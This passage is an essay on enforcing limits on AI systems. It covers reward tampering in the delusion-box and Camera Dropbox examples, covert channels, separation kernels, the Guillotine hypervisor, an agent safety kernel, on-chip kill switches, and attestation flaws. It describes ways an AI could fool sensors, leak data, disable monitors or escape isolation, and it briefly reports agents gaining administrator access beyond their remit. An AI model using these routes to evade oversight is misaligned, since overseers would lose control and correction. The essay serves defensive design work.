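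An earlier thought experiment makes the same point about code that nobody can modify. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau gave an idealised agent a "delusion box", a device that lets it replace its observations with any others it chooses. In the first part of the paper, the agent's program is fixed. If the agent seeks reward and receives it as part of its observations, it can use the box to give itself the maximum reward of 1 for ever.

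Their argument for when it would do so takes a few lines. Let p be the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if the box exists but it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least p. Leaving it alone is worth at most p × r̄ + (1 − p), which generously assumes full reward in a world with no box. Using the box is better once

p > 1 / (2 − r̄)

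An agent that expects an honest reward of 0.5 will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists, and one that expects 0.9 will use it by the time it is about 91% sure. Ring and Orseau argue that agents built to reach a goal or to predict their observations would use it too. Only an agent built to gain knowledge would avoid relying on it, because it learns nothing about the outside world from observations it has written itself. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that these arguments are not complete proofs, and the agents are too idealised for any computer to run.

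Trained agents have done something similar on a small scale. *MONA* (2025) describes a toy environment called Camera Dropbox, in which an agent earns a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole. A camera watching the hole ends the episode when a box goes in. If the agent first pushes another box in front of the camera, it can collect the reward more than once. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the project's released data that after ordinary reinforcement learning the agent exploited this in 91.5% of cases and did the intended task in 7.7%. The training method that *MONA* proposes, which combines short planning horizons with approval from a far-sighted overseer, reduced the exploit rate to zero. The board has only 16 squares, so the result is weak evidence of how often a large model would try this. It does show that an agent can learn to block the camera through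 ordinary training, without any access to the camera's workings.

### Inputs that act as programs

A designer can at least list in advance the ways an AI could influence a verifier through permitted inputs. Unusual inputs might also drive the device into states its designer never intended, which is more troubling. Security researchers call the result a weird machine. Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* traces the idea to a description of attacks as finding a machine inside the target and programming it with crafted inputs.

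Dullien formally defines a weird machine in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*. Every program is an attempt to imitate the finite-state machine its designer intended. The computer running the program has vastly more possible states than that machine needs. Some correspond to the intended machine's states, some are brief steps between them, and Dullien calls the rest weird states. If a bug or hardware fault puts the computer into a weird state, the program keeps applying its usual operations to data they were never meant for. The result is a weird machine, and each further input works as an instruction to it.

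Dullien concludes, "Sending input is the same thing as programming." This bears directly on circuits with no instruction set. On this view, the burst counter has a tiny instruction set, in which a command above 80 means "add one, up to three" and any other command means "reset". A weird machine is dangerous because nobody has mapped its states, but the counter's instructions are harmless because they can reach only four states, all of them intended.

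Dullien's example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 secrets, each with a password, and releases a secret to anyone who sends its password. He wrote one version that keeps the records in a plain array and another that keeps them in linked lists, where each record stores the location of the next. He imagined an attacker who can flip one chosen bit of memory at any moment. With linked lists, a single damaged link can make the program read part of one record as a different record, and the attacker can obtain a secret without guessing its password. With the array, Dullien proved that the flipped bit helps the attacker no more than about 10,000 extra messages would, which is a small gain against some four billion possible passwords.

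The attacker doesn't change the program or divert it from its normal order of instructions in either version, and the example assumes a Harvard architecture. So protecting the program from modification was not enough, and the difference between the versions came from how the designer arranged the data. Dullien concludes more broadly that complexity helps the attacker, and that the attacker needs far less of it than people tend to think.

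The pump comparator has no stored state, so it has no weird states to enter. No pattern of bits on its eight input wires is malformed, too long or ambiguous. The burst counter does store state, but its two bits have exactly four patterns and the design uses all of them, so it has no weird states either.

A slightly larger circuit can have states that its designer didn't intend. A counter that runs from zero to four has five intended states and needs three bits to store them, but three bits have eight patterns, so three are unused. Ordinary commands should never produce the unused patterns, but an electrical fault might, and the designer may never have thought about how the wiring would respond. The remedy is to make the unused patterns fail-closed, so that a fault that produces one blocks the action. An engineer can check that the wiring does this because the full table has only 2,048 rows.

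The problem returns when a complicated component processes the AI's output before it reaches the comparator. Suppose the AI sends its commands as text messages of varying length, and a decoder extracts the speed. A decoder that holds a message of up to 1,000 bytes has 8,000 bits of storage, or about 10²⁴⁰⁸ possible states, which is too many to inspect one by one. If the decoder is a program on a small processor, the verifier also regains the instruction set that the designer worked to remove.

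Whether this defeats the check depends on where the motor gets its number. If the decoder writes one number onto eight wires that feed both the comparator and the motor, the comparator will block a speed of 150 even when the decoder has badly misread the command. If the decoder sends the speed to each separately, it might send 90 to the comparator and 150 to the motor. The check can also fail if the pumps have different limits and the decoder reports which pump a command is for. If it reports the wrong pump, the comparator will check the right number against the wrong limit, even though every gate is working as designed.

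### Sensors the AI does not control

Defenders of fixed circuits have a good reply to most of this, which is that the verifier should not rely on the AI's reports. Suppose the comparator is meant to stop the pump whenever its actual speed exceeds 100. A sensor on the pump's shaft, rather than the AI, could send the speed to the comparator over its own wire.

| Actual speed | AI's report | Verdict from the report | Sensor reading | Verdict from the sensor |
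|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | Pass | 90 | Pass |
| 130 | 130 | Block | 130 | Block |
| 130 | 95 | Pass | 130 | Block |
| 110 | 110 | Block | 99 (reads 10% low) | Pass |

If the verifier's input is the AI's report, the AI can get a pass at any pump speed by reporting 95. If the input comes from the sensor, the AI can still influence the verdict, but only by changing the pump's speed. It must then run the pump at 100 or less to pass, which is what the check was meant to ensure. The V = f(x, r) argument still holds, but the influence it establishes is no longer a problem.

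The sensor's wiring to the comparator has to be entirely separate from the AI's computer. If the signal passes through that computer first, the comparator is relying on the AI's report of the reading. If the AI needs the reading too, the designer can send it a copy over a one-way link. The designer should also check the sensor itself, because many digital sensors contain a small processor with updatable firmware.

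The last row of the table shows a failure that can happen without an attacker. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in AI systems with physical bodies, lists calibration drift, wear and random faults alongside deliberate spoofing, and notes that accidents and attacks can lead to the same unsafe outcome. If an AI noticed that the sensor was reading low, it could run the pump faster. A sensor that fails and reads zero is worse, because the comparator then passes everything. The designer can guard against that by blocking whenever the motor draws power but the sensor reports no movement.

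Clarkson and Schneider suggest that a system might combine trusted and untrusted sensors if the untrusted ones can't corrupt the result too much. For the pump, the comparator could block if either the sensor reading or the AI's report exceeds 100. An honest report would then compensate for the miscalibrated sensor in the last row, and a dishonest one could never turn a block into a pass. The AI could still stop the pump at any time, which would be a serious risk if the pump cooled a reactor. With two trusted sensors, the comparator could instead use the middle of the three readings. If the trusted sensors read 118 and 120, the result stays within that range whatever the AI reports.

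Separate wiring doesn't protect a sensor from an AI that can act on the sensor's surroundings. The camera in Camera Dropbox was independent in this sense, and the agent put a box in front of it. Independence may even give an AI more reason to tamper. Everitt and colleagues point out that when an agent and its reward function share observations, the agent has some reason to keep them accurate because it needs them to plan. If the two use different observations, the agent loses nothing by corrupting the ones it doesn't use. An AI that only outputs a speed command has few ways to interfere with a sensor bolted to the shaft, but it would have many more if it also directed a maintenance robot.

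For some checks, no independent sensor exists. A simple device can measure speed, pressure or temperature, but detecting a crack in a part is harder. In Sudhakar's inspection station, that information comes only from the neural networks that the circuit is supposed to guard against. A second camera with its own classifier would help if the first were corrupted, but it would be another complex system that the same image could fool. When the AI's output is a legal argument or software, there is nothing to attach a sensor to. A circuit can measure the length of the text, but judging whether it is sound requires reading what the AI wrote.

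## The case for isolating the AI instead

Even when no circuit can judge what an AI produces, people can restrict where the output goes. Harmful software does little damage if the machine that wrote it has no network connection and nobody runs the code. Those who favour isolation therefore focus on which memory the AI's own machine lets it write to, which devices it can reach and how fast someone can cut it off. The pump comparator protects one control line, but isolation has to cover every other route, including the maintenance line that the AI could use to bypass the comparator.

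### Confining a program

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data. Access controls can keep the program away from the customer's other files, but the program might still pass the confidential data to the program's owner. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem.

Some leaks are obvious, such as writing a file or sending a message, but others are harder to spot. If the system doesn't let two programs open the same file at once, one program can signal a bit by holding the file open, and a cooperating program can read the bit by trying to open it. A program can also vary how heavily it uses the disk while a cooperating program measures how much the whole system slows down. Lampson called this last kind a covert channel, meaning one that nobody intended to carry information. The amount charged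 on the customer's bill can also carry a message.

The pump can leak information, much as the bill can. Each permitted command carries 6.7 bits, so ten commands can carry an eight-character password to anyone who can measure the pump's speed.

The simplest remedy is total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program. Lampson thought this "quite impractical", because even ordinary input and output involve the supervisor, the software that manages the machine. The alternative was to trust the supervisor and let the customer decide what the program puts into each remaining channel. A less demanding option was to accept some leakage and limit its rate. The pump's owner could allow only four speeds, which would cut each command from 6.7 bits to 2. Covert channels are harder to close. According to Purdue University's slides on his 1975 reply, Steven Lipner concluded that closing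 them seems to impose an "unreasonable performance penalty".

### Separate machines on one processor

In *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, Rushby (1981) started from a system of physically separate computers joined by a few wires. Much of its security comes from the fact that computers with no wire between them can't communicate directly. A separation kernel is a small piece of software that recreates this arrangement on a single processor, so that each program runs as if it had a machine to itself. Particular components, rather than the kernel, enforce the rules about which messages are acceptable, and engineers can verify these components one at a time.

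One working kernel, built at Britain's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, occupied about 5,000 words of memory. It gave each program a fixed block of memory and did no scheduling. It also excluded direct memory access, a feature of many computers that lets devices write to memory without going through the processor's protection. Other kernels supervise this feature, which makes them more complex.

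Rushby also worked out what to prove about such a kernel. Call two of the programs red and black. Let x be the state of the whole machine, let red(x) and black(x) be the parts that each program can see, and let op be any operation the machine performs for red. Two of Rushby's six conditions are

red(op(x)) = op_red(red(x))

black(op(x)) = black(x)

The first of the six conditions requires that an operation run for one program, red, give the result it would have given on a machine of red's own. The second requires that the operation change nothing for the other program, black. The other four cover devices and the choice of the next operation. If the two programs are meant to share one channel, Rushby cuts it in the model by replacing the shared memory cell with two unconnected ones, then tries to prove that red and black are completely isolated. If the proof succeeds, that channel was the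 only one between them.

A proven separation kernel weakens the case for circuits without instructions. It would protect even the four-instruction pump check from an AI on the same processor, because no operation performed for the AI could change the 100 in cell 500. But the trusted computing base, all the parts that must work correctly for the security claim to hold, would then include both the kernel and the processor. That base is far smaller for the comparator whose limit is built into its gates.

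### Guillotine

Modern processors share more between programs than Rushby's model covers. Caches and other internal structures keep traces of one program's work that another can sometimes detect. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) therefore proposes a return to separate hardware, in a design for a hypervisor, the software that runs other software inside a controlled environment. The AI would run on "model cores", and the hypervisor would run on different cores with their own memory. No wire would run from the model cores to that memory, but the hypervisor could halt a model core, read or change its memory, step it through one instruction at a time or power it down. It could also stop the AI from creating new executable code while running.

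The AI could still write to its working memory and to one region that it shares with the hypervisor. To use a disk, a network card or a GPU (the type of chip that does most of an AI model's arithmetic), it would put a request in the shared region and signal a hypervisor core, which would carry out the request if it was "reasonable". The shared region gives the AI no direct access to the hypervisor's code, but software has to interpret whatever the AI puts there, so Dullien's point about inputs acting as programs applies. Software that checks shared data and then reads it again has a known type of weakness, because the data may have changed in between. The hypervisor can avoid this by copying each request into private memory and using only the copy. Mickens and colleagues also want the hypervisor to be small and formally verified.

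Physical fail-safes back up the software. Guillotine has six isolation levels:

1. "Standard" gives the AI monitored access to its devices.
2. "Probation" restricts its inputs or outputs, or adds logging.
3. "Severed" closes all its channels but leaves the cores on for inspection.
4. "Offline" cuts the power and disconnects the cables.
5. "Decapitation" damages the cables, so that someone has to replace them.
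6. "Immolation" destroys the equipment, for instance by fire or flooding.

Seven administrators control the isolation level. Any three can tighten it, but relaxing it takes five, so an AI trying to talk its way out would have to persuade five people. It would also need five on its side to prevent a tightening, since with only four, the other three could still act. The drawback is that three corrupted administrators can take the system down. The hypervisor and the administrators' console also exchange a regular "heartbeat" signal, and the system goes offline if either side stops receiving it, so the AI would gain nothing by cutting the connection.

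Guillotine's weak point is the detector of malicious behaviour that is supposed to raise the alarm. The design includes this detector in the trusted computing base but treats it as a black box. Current detectors are not good enough for that role. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) gives Anthropic's results for the monitoring described in its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Of 40 specially designed simulated attacks, the monitoring missed 20 in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten. Guillotine is also a workshop proposal, and Mickens and colleagues report no prototype.

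### The Unfireable Safety Kernel

A more recent system exists as working code. Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, describe a separate program that approves or refuses each consequential action by an AI agent. They argue that an agent can reach any safety check that runs inside its own process, and they set four requirements for a better one:

- **Process separation:** the control runs in its own process, and the agent can't write to its code, configuration, decision logic or stored state.
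- **The only path:** every consequential action passes through the control before it takes effect, because the deployment offers no other route.
- **Fail-closed:** if the control doesn't answer, or its signature doesn't verify, the action doesn't happen. If the control is missing at startup, the agent doesn't start.
- **Outside evidence:** each permitted action leaves a log entry that outsiders can verify, and the log carries signatures from a key that the control doesn't hold.

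The first two items on the list are close to Anderson's requirements that a monitor be tamper-proof and check every request. The list includes nothing like Anderson's third requirement, that the monitor be small enough to test completely.

Everything that enforces these properties is software. The kernel is a compiled Rust program. Four checkpoints sit in front of it: a web gateway, a layer in the application, a hook at each tool call and a client library. A Python program holds the policies that have to change during use, and callers with a "worker" role can register limited changes to them. An agent that obtained a worker's key would therefore be able to make those changes too. The human operator holds the signing key and a kill switch that sets the agent's permitted autonomy to zero.

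Dobrin and Chmiel tested the kernel on a replica of a production system, where an adversarial agent tried to modify the system's components 1,000 times. The kernel blocked all 704 attempts on safety-critical parts and allowed the 296 harmless ones. With the kill switch on, it blocked all 300 further attempts, including harmless ones. The results are encouraging for attacks the developers thought of, but no outside team has yet attacked a live deployment. Dobrin and Chmiel also assumed that the agent couldn't read the operator's key or write to the policy program's environment. An agent with administrator access to the kernel's host, like the access OpenAI's agents gained on a research cluster, could probably at least write to that environment.

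The developers also have a machine-checked proof that the shipped code fails closed, but it covers only a very small function, which decides whether a client may call the kernel again after earlier failures. The function has three states and two yes-or-no inputs, making twelve cases, compared with 1,024 for the burst counter. The signing code, the log and the policy evaluation have tests but no proof. The proven function also belongs to the client that calls the kernel, and if that client shares a process with the agent, Dobrin and Chmiel's own argument implies that the agent can reach the function. It is small enough to be built from a handful of logic gates outside the agent's machine.

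### Brakes inside the chip

Large models run across many machines, so stopping one takes more than switching off a single machine. Axios reports that at OpenAI, an AI monitor currently alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. The company aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases. Several researchers propose building the shutdown mechanism into the AI chips.

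In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) looked for ways to slow a GPU by degrees. They simulated an Nvidia A100 and settled on four limits in its memory system. Three apply to the size, delay and response rate of the large shared cache, a fast memory near the processing cores. The fourth limits access to the smaller memory inside each core.

The effect of each limit depends on whether the language model is reading a prompt or writing its answer. During reading, cutting the cache to an eighth of its size lowers performance by 80%, but lengthening the delay eightfold lowers it by only 3%. During writing, the longer delay lowers performance by 80% and the smaller cache by 3%. Slowing both stages that much would require both limits.

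The circuits are simple. In the one that limits the response rate, a counter counts clock cycles, a comparator checks the count against a chosen interval, and the cache may send one response per interval. This takes about 10,400 one-bit storage cells, a negligible number on such a chip. The interval is a changeable reference value, but the design gives software no access to it. All this hardware works quickly. Of the three limits that Ma and Forzani timed, the slowest needs about 80,000 cycles to take full effect, or 57 microseconds at the A100's clock speed. (The paper gives 50 milliseconds, apparently a slip in the units.)

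An 80% cut in speed makes a job take five times as long. That leaves more time to stop a long attack, but a harmful command may be only a few words long. An AI with access to other chips could also move its work there.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes stopping the chip entirely unless it keeps receiving permission to run. Thousands of small "security blocks" would each control an essential operation, such as addition. Each block has a usage allowance that starts at zero and falls by one with every operation, and the block halts when it has no allowance left. To get more, the block generates a random number and sends it to an outside authoriser, who returns a signed licence for that number. The block checks the signature against a public key fixed in its wiring. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an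 Nvidia H100.

Petrie's main concern is people who steal or divert chips, and the scheme works less well against a rogue AI. An AI in an authorised data centre runs on valid licences. If the authoriser stops signing, the AI keeps running until its allowance runs out. That could be days, because Petrie suggests licences long enough that a network failure won't halt legitimate users. Licensing also sends about 10 kilobytes of random-looking numbers out of the data centre. Petrie acknowledges that this may raise worries about data theft, which is much the same problem as Lampson's bill.

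*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, April 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, describes a chip that waits for a stop signal instead. A trusted external monitor sends a 64-byte trigger, and a module on the chip authenticates it with a stored secret key. A counter lets the module reject replayed triggers. Authentication takes about 1,376 cycles, roughly a microsecond at the A100's clock speed, and the module occupies less than one millionth of a GPU's die area. Forzani implemented and verified the circuit design for two small GPUs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU.

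The module looks for triggers in data on its way to memory. An AI can write any data there, but it can't forge a valid trigger without the key. Storing a secret key on the chip is riskier than storing Petrie's public key, because anyone who extracts the secret key can forge triggers. Giving each chip its own key would limit the damage. A more basic problem is that the chip keeps running if no trigger arrives, so an AI could avoid a shutdown by disabling the monitor. Petrie's blocks would eventually stop in that situation.

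| Design | Who issues the trigger | What the AI can still write to | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guillotine | A detector or the administrators | Its own memory and the shared request region | Proposed |
| Unfireable Safety Kernel | The operator | Requests to the kernel, and some policy if it obtains a worker's key | Working software |
| Memory throttling | Left open: an on-chip detector or an outside authority | Ordinary GPU memory | Simulated |
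| Embedded off-switches | An authoriser, by withholding licences | Ordinary GPU memory, and possibly the untrusted channel that carries licences | Proposed |
| Princeton kill switch | A trusted external monitor | Ordinary GPU memory, including data the module inspects | Circuit design for two small GPUs |

In a companion thesis, *The AI Kill Switch*, Malek (2026) developed the limit on memory inside the cores as far as a circuit design. Commercial chips are far from including such a limit. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates enforcement built into hardware among the least mature of 20 mechanisms. Ansari also cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to deploy widely. That category includes both Petrie's blocks and the programmable "guarantee processors" of rival designs.

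Petrie leaves open who the authoriser should be, and Ma and Forzani likewise leave the trigger to others. One answer is in the *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in July 2026. According to Representative Lieu, one of its sponsors, companies would have to remain able to throttle or shut off their most powerful systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or, as a last resort, a shutdown.

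### A comparator at the boundary

Isolation limits what an AI can reach, but someone must still decide which uses of that reach are acceptable. Guillotine's hypervisor carries out "reasonable" requests, but the design doesn't define what counts as reasonable. Dobrin and Chmiel's kernel allows whatever the operator's policy allows, and a throttled chip can still issue the same bad command a little later. Lampson described this problem in 1973, noting that besides leaking data, a program "may not perform as advertised", and he knew of no general technical remedy short of certifying the program. The program's customer would at least have the incorrect output as evidence for a claim, but if the program controls a pump, the evidence may be a wrecked motor.

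A fixed comparator can make a small part of that decision. Rushby's encryption unit contained something similar. The software that sent message headers over its unencrypted bypass was too large to verify, so Rushby added a "censor", a simple checker that made sure the traffic looked like headers and not message text. Someone could still hide information in valid headers, but much less of it. The censor was software in its own box, while the pump comparator does the same kind of job in logic gates.

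Suppose the AI runs on Guillotine's model cores and the pump is one of its devices. A speed command goes from the AI to the shared memory, then to the hypervisor and finally to the motor. The comparator belongs just before the motor, where it checks the number the motor will receive. There it blocks a command of 150 even if the AI has taken over the hypervisor. If it sat between the AI and the hypervisor, software could change the number after the check.

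Isolation in turn helps the comparator. The comparator's seven gates cannot protect the pump's maintenance line, the comparator's own power supply or the system that orders replacement parts, but the hypervisor can block the AI's access to all three.

The comparator could also supply an alarm that doesn't depend on interpreting the AI's behaviour. A small counter could count blocked commands and, after the third, send a signal over a one-way link to move Guillotine to "severed". The AI could then cut itself off at any time by sending 150 three times, so the designer has to choose what the pump does without the AI.

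## The case for attestation and programmable verifiers

Isolation depends on software such as Guillotine's hypervisor, so anyone relying on it needs to know that the machine is really running that software. Attestation gets this information from a part of the chip that the machine's main software doesn't control. A report from the main software wouldn't be enough, because an AI that had replaced the hypervisor could make the replacement send the same report. If attestation works, an ordinary program can be a trustworthy check and enforce much richer rules than a single speed limit.

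### How a machine proves what it is running

Chip makers offer attestation as part of a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor feature that protects a program from other software on the same machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains AMD's version, which protects whole virtual machines (simulated computers that share one physical computer). The main chip contains a small secure processor, which has its own firmware and starts before the main cores. It gives each virtual machine a key that encrypts its memory, and the hypervisor never receives that key.

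AMD designed all this assuming that the hypervisor is hostile. That assumption fits the AI problem well because an AI with administrator access to a server would have roughly the powers of a hostile hypervisor.

Suppose the pump's owner runs the four-instruction check in a protected virtual machine on the AI's own server. A controller next to the pump must verify that the check is genuine before accepting any commands.

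As the virtual machine starts, the secure processor loads its memory one page at a time and computes a hash, a fixed-length fingerprint that almost certainly changes if any bit of the data changes. With every page it updates a running fingerprint, the digest:

new digest = H(old digest, H(page contents), page address, page type, permissions)

H is SHA-384, a standard hash function with a 384-bit output. Each digest is part of the input to the next, so the final value depends on every measured page and on the loading order. If cell 500 contained 255 instead of 100 at this point, the final digest would be different.

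To sign the digest, the secure processor needs a key that no other software can access. AMD fuses a secret into each chip during manufacturing, and the secure processor derives a signing key from that secret and its current firmware version. Each chip therefore has its own key, and a firmware update gives it a new one. AMD issues a certificate for the matching public key, and anyone can trace that certificate back to AMD's root key.

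The pump's controller now sends a challenge, a random number it has never used before. The virtual machine passes the number to the secure processor, which puts it into a report of about one kilobyte, along with the digest, the firmware version and settings such as whether debugging is on. The secure processor signs the report, and the virtual machine sends it back. An AI that altered the program couldn't reuse a report from before the change, because that report would contain a different number.

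The controller checks the certificates against its own copy of AMD's root key, confirms that AMD hasn't revoked them, and verifies the signature. It also compares the random number with the one it sent, the firmware version with the lowest it accepts, and the digest with the expected one. The owner must compute the expected digest in advance from the same files, so each file must be byte-for-byte identical in every build. If one file contains a timestamp that changes between builds, the digest changes too, and a machine running the right software fails the check.

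The decisive step is a comparison with a reference value, much like the pump comparator's, except that the value being checked is a 384-bit digest of a whole program. AMD offers an option to make this comparison in the chip. The owner signs the expected digest beforehand, and the secure processor aborts the launch if the actual digest differs. Without this option, the controller can detect a modified program only after the program starts.

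### What a valid report leaves open

A valid report proves that a genuine AMD chip, with the stated firmware, started a virtual machine from exactly these bytes, but not that the bytes are correct. Asad and colleagues describe this as "identity, not behavior". If the owner had typed 120 instead of 100 by mistake, the report would still confirm the program with 120 in it.

The report also doesn't cover what happens after the launch. If the AI finds a flaw in the virtual machine's operating system an hour later and uses it to change cell 500 to 255, the next report will have a valid signature and a fresh random number, which shows that the report is new, but the digest will still be the one from the launch. Software that the virtual machine loads later from disk or over the network isn't in the digest either, unless the measured code checks it.

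A hostile hypervisor can also simply stop the virtual machine, and AMD doesn't try to prevent that. The pump's controller must therefore be fail-closed.

A less obvious gap is that the report may describe a different machine from the one receiving the client's data. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that a client can verify a legitimate server and still send its encrypted data to a compromised one. They tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. Asad and colleagues describe tying the two together by including a hash of the connection's public key in the signed report, and they treat this as proof that the connection ends inside the attested machine. Sardar's results are a reason to doubt that. The pump's controller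 might get a valid report from one server while taking its commands from another.

### How well the protection has held

In 2025, researchers published three physical attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that each use a small device fitted between a server's processor and its memory. The Battering RAM device costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers led the work. Intel acknowledges that WireTap and Battering RAM can expose attestation keys, and anyone who has such a key can sign false reports. Those two worked only on an older type of memory, but TEE.fail works on current servers. SecurityWeek quotes its discoverers as saying that TEE.fail also breaks attestation for Nvidia's GPUs, which relies on the processor's protected virtual machines.

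*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the way the processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address is encrypted the same way each time, and fixing that requires changes to the hardware. In a newer attack, *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) exploited a different weakness, using $159 of parts to make processors accept out-of-date memory contents as current. On Intel's TDX, the counterpart of AMD's system, they gave their own virtual machine the launch digest of a legitimate one, and the processor issued a valid report for it. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) adds that the attacker must already control the server's software and needs brief access to the machine.

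The manufacturers have mostly replied that physical attacks are out of scope. For this reason, AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company has no plans to fix TEE.fail, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model" these products are supposed to address. The customer's position is odd because, as Asad and colleagues explain, the customer distrusts the cloud company as the operator of the hypervisor but trusts it not to tamper with the hardware. AMD has sometimes gone beyond its stated scope. *AMD's SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists firmware fixes from December 2025 for another physical attack that the company considers outside its threat model.

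The manufacturers' position is easier to defend when the threat is a rogue AI than when it is a dishonest cloud company. An AI can't fit a device into a server without a robot or a person to do it, and *TEE Anchor* notes that guarded data centres are more resistant to such attacks.

Attacks that need only software are more worrying here, and several appeared in 2026. In April, researchers disclosed Fabricked, which can forge attestation reports on AMD servers. Tom's Hardware reports that AMD issued patches for three generations of processors. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes the attacker as someone with administrative privileges. In September, XCA's *Mior* (2026) described an attack in which a malicious hypervisor can also forge valid reports, or read and change the memory of protected virtual machines. Intel also disclosed high-severity flaws in the firmware that runs TDX,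 and published updates for them, in February and again in August.

A firmware update can fix most of these flaws, and a remote checker can then refuse reports from older versions. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes an attack that this doesn't stop. Shen and Qin used only software to run their own code on the secure processor of an older AMD generation and extract the secret from which the chip derives its signing keys. AMD patched the flaw that let them run their code, but a patch can't change a secret fused into the chip. Anyone who already has the secret can forge a signed report for any firmware version, including the patched one.

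### Two lists of trusted parts

The trusted computing base of the pump check depends heavily on how the owner builds it:

| What the owner has to trust | Attested program on the AI's server | Comparator with its limit in the gates |
|---|---|---|
| Circuitry | The whole processor chip, including cores, caches and secure processor | Seven gates |
| Firmware | The secure processor's firmware and the main cores' microcode | None |
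| Software | The four instructions and the operating system around them | None |
| Secret keys | The secret in the chip and AMD's root keys | None |
| Cryptography | A cipher, a signature scheme and a hash function | None |
| Reference values | The limit of 100 and the expected digest | The limit of 100 |
| Remote checking | AMD's certificate service and the pump's controller | None |
| Physical access | Nobody tampers with the server's hardware | Nobody replaces the chip or wires around it |
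| Manufacturer | AMD | Whoever made the chip |
| Line to the motor | The controller accepts only commands from the attested program | The only line runs through the comparator |

The controller has to process certificates and signatures, so in practice it is another computer running a program, and the owner has to protect it too.

The two columns differ least on physical access. Someone who can open a server to fit a device can probably also run a wire around a comparator, which takes less skill. The comparator's advantage is against software attacks, because every software-only attack of 2026 went through firmware, and the comparator has none. But it enforces only one rule about one number. An attested program could allow higher speeds in cold weather or lower the limit as the pump ages, and its owner would need only a new expected digest each time the program changed.

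### The guarantee processor

Attestation shows what a machine is running but doesn't stop anyone from running something else. A group of researchers wants to add enforcement with "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEG, which they describe in reports commissioned by ARIA, a British research funding agency. The first report, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure together with a "guarantee processor". (Petrie also designed the off-switch blocks that need regular licences.) The guarantee processor would ideally be general-purpose, with a published design. It would observe what goes into and out of the AI chip and sign claims about it, such as that a training run used less than a certain amount of computation. It could also block work that breaks a rule.

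If someone tampers with the enclosure, sensors trigger a mechanism that erases all secret keys. In a stricter version, it also destroys the AI chip, for instance by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses. This is the only action that nobody can undo, and Petrie and colleagues keep the mechanism entirely separate from the programmable guarantee processor so that nobody can set it off remotely.

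The second report, Petrie and Aarne's *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), sets out an "interlock" design in which all data and instructions for the AI chip would pass through a component that the guarantee processor can read and control. The guarantee processor could then do its job without relying on the AI chip's internal workings. The pump comparator also sits on the motor's only control line, but it handles eight bits at a time, while an Nvidia H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring chips and about three terabytes a second with its own memory. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the traffic between chips would take the equivalent of 3% of the H100's computing power, and encrypting the memory traffic 11%. They therefore favour the network card, which carries far less data and which other companies can replace without the chip maker's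 help.

The ability to run general-purpose logic comes first in their list of 25 requirements. Their main reason is that nobody knows yet which rules will matter. AI technology and governments' needs both change quickly, and the data centres now under construction may still be in use after 2030. A limit on training computation wired into a chip could not later be changed into a test of what the trained model can do. Programs also help with privacy, because the guarantee processor could examine confidential details on the spot and release only the conclusion, which might make inspection acceptable to rival states. Some rules concern thousands of chips at once. Each chip on its own appears to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication, so the guarantee processors have to combine their data. An essay by the think tank IFP adds that designers must be able to fix security flaws found after deployment.

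These are good reasons, but a programmable verifier brings back the problem that fixed circuits avoid. The guarantee processor has an instruction set, keeps its rules as data in memory, and includes a write path for updates. Each update would need signatures from enough of the parties named in advance. Those parties could be just the chip's owner or a group of states. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that a guarantee processor might block its AI chip unless it receives new firmware every three months or so. That would keep owners from refusing security fixes, but it would also use the write path on every chip about four times a year.

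Software in the interlock is more exposed because it has to process whatever the AI sends out, so Dullien's warning about inputs that act as programs applies to it directly. Petrie and Aarne expect the guarantee processor to be smaller, simpler and easier to audit than the AI chip. They suggest publishing its design, or using three processors from different manufacturers and letting them vote. The closest existing comparison is AMD's secure processor, which is also a small, dedicated processor with its own firmware. Shen and Qin got their own code to run on it. AMD's processor is not open to the kind of public audit that Petrie and Aarne want. Such an audit might have caught the flaws earlier, but that is hard to know.

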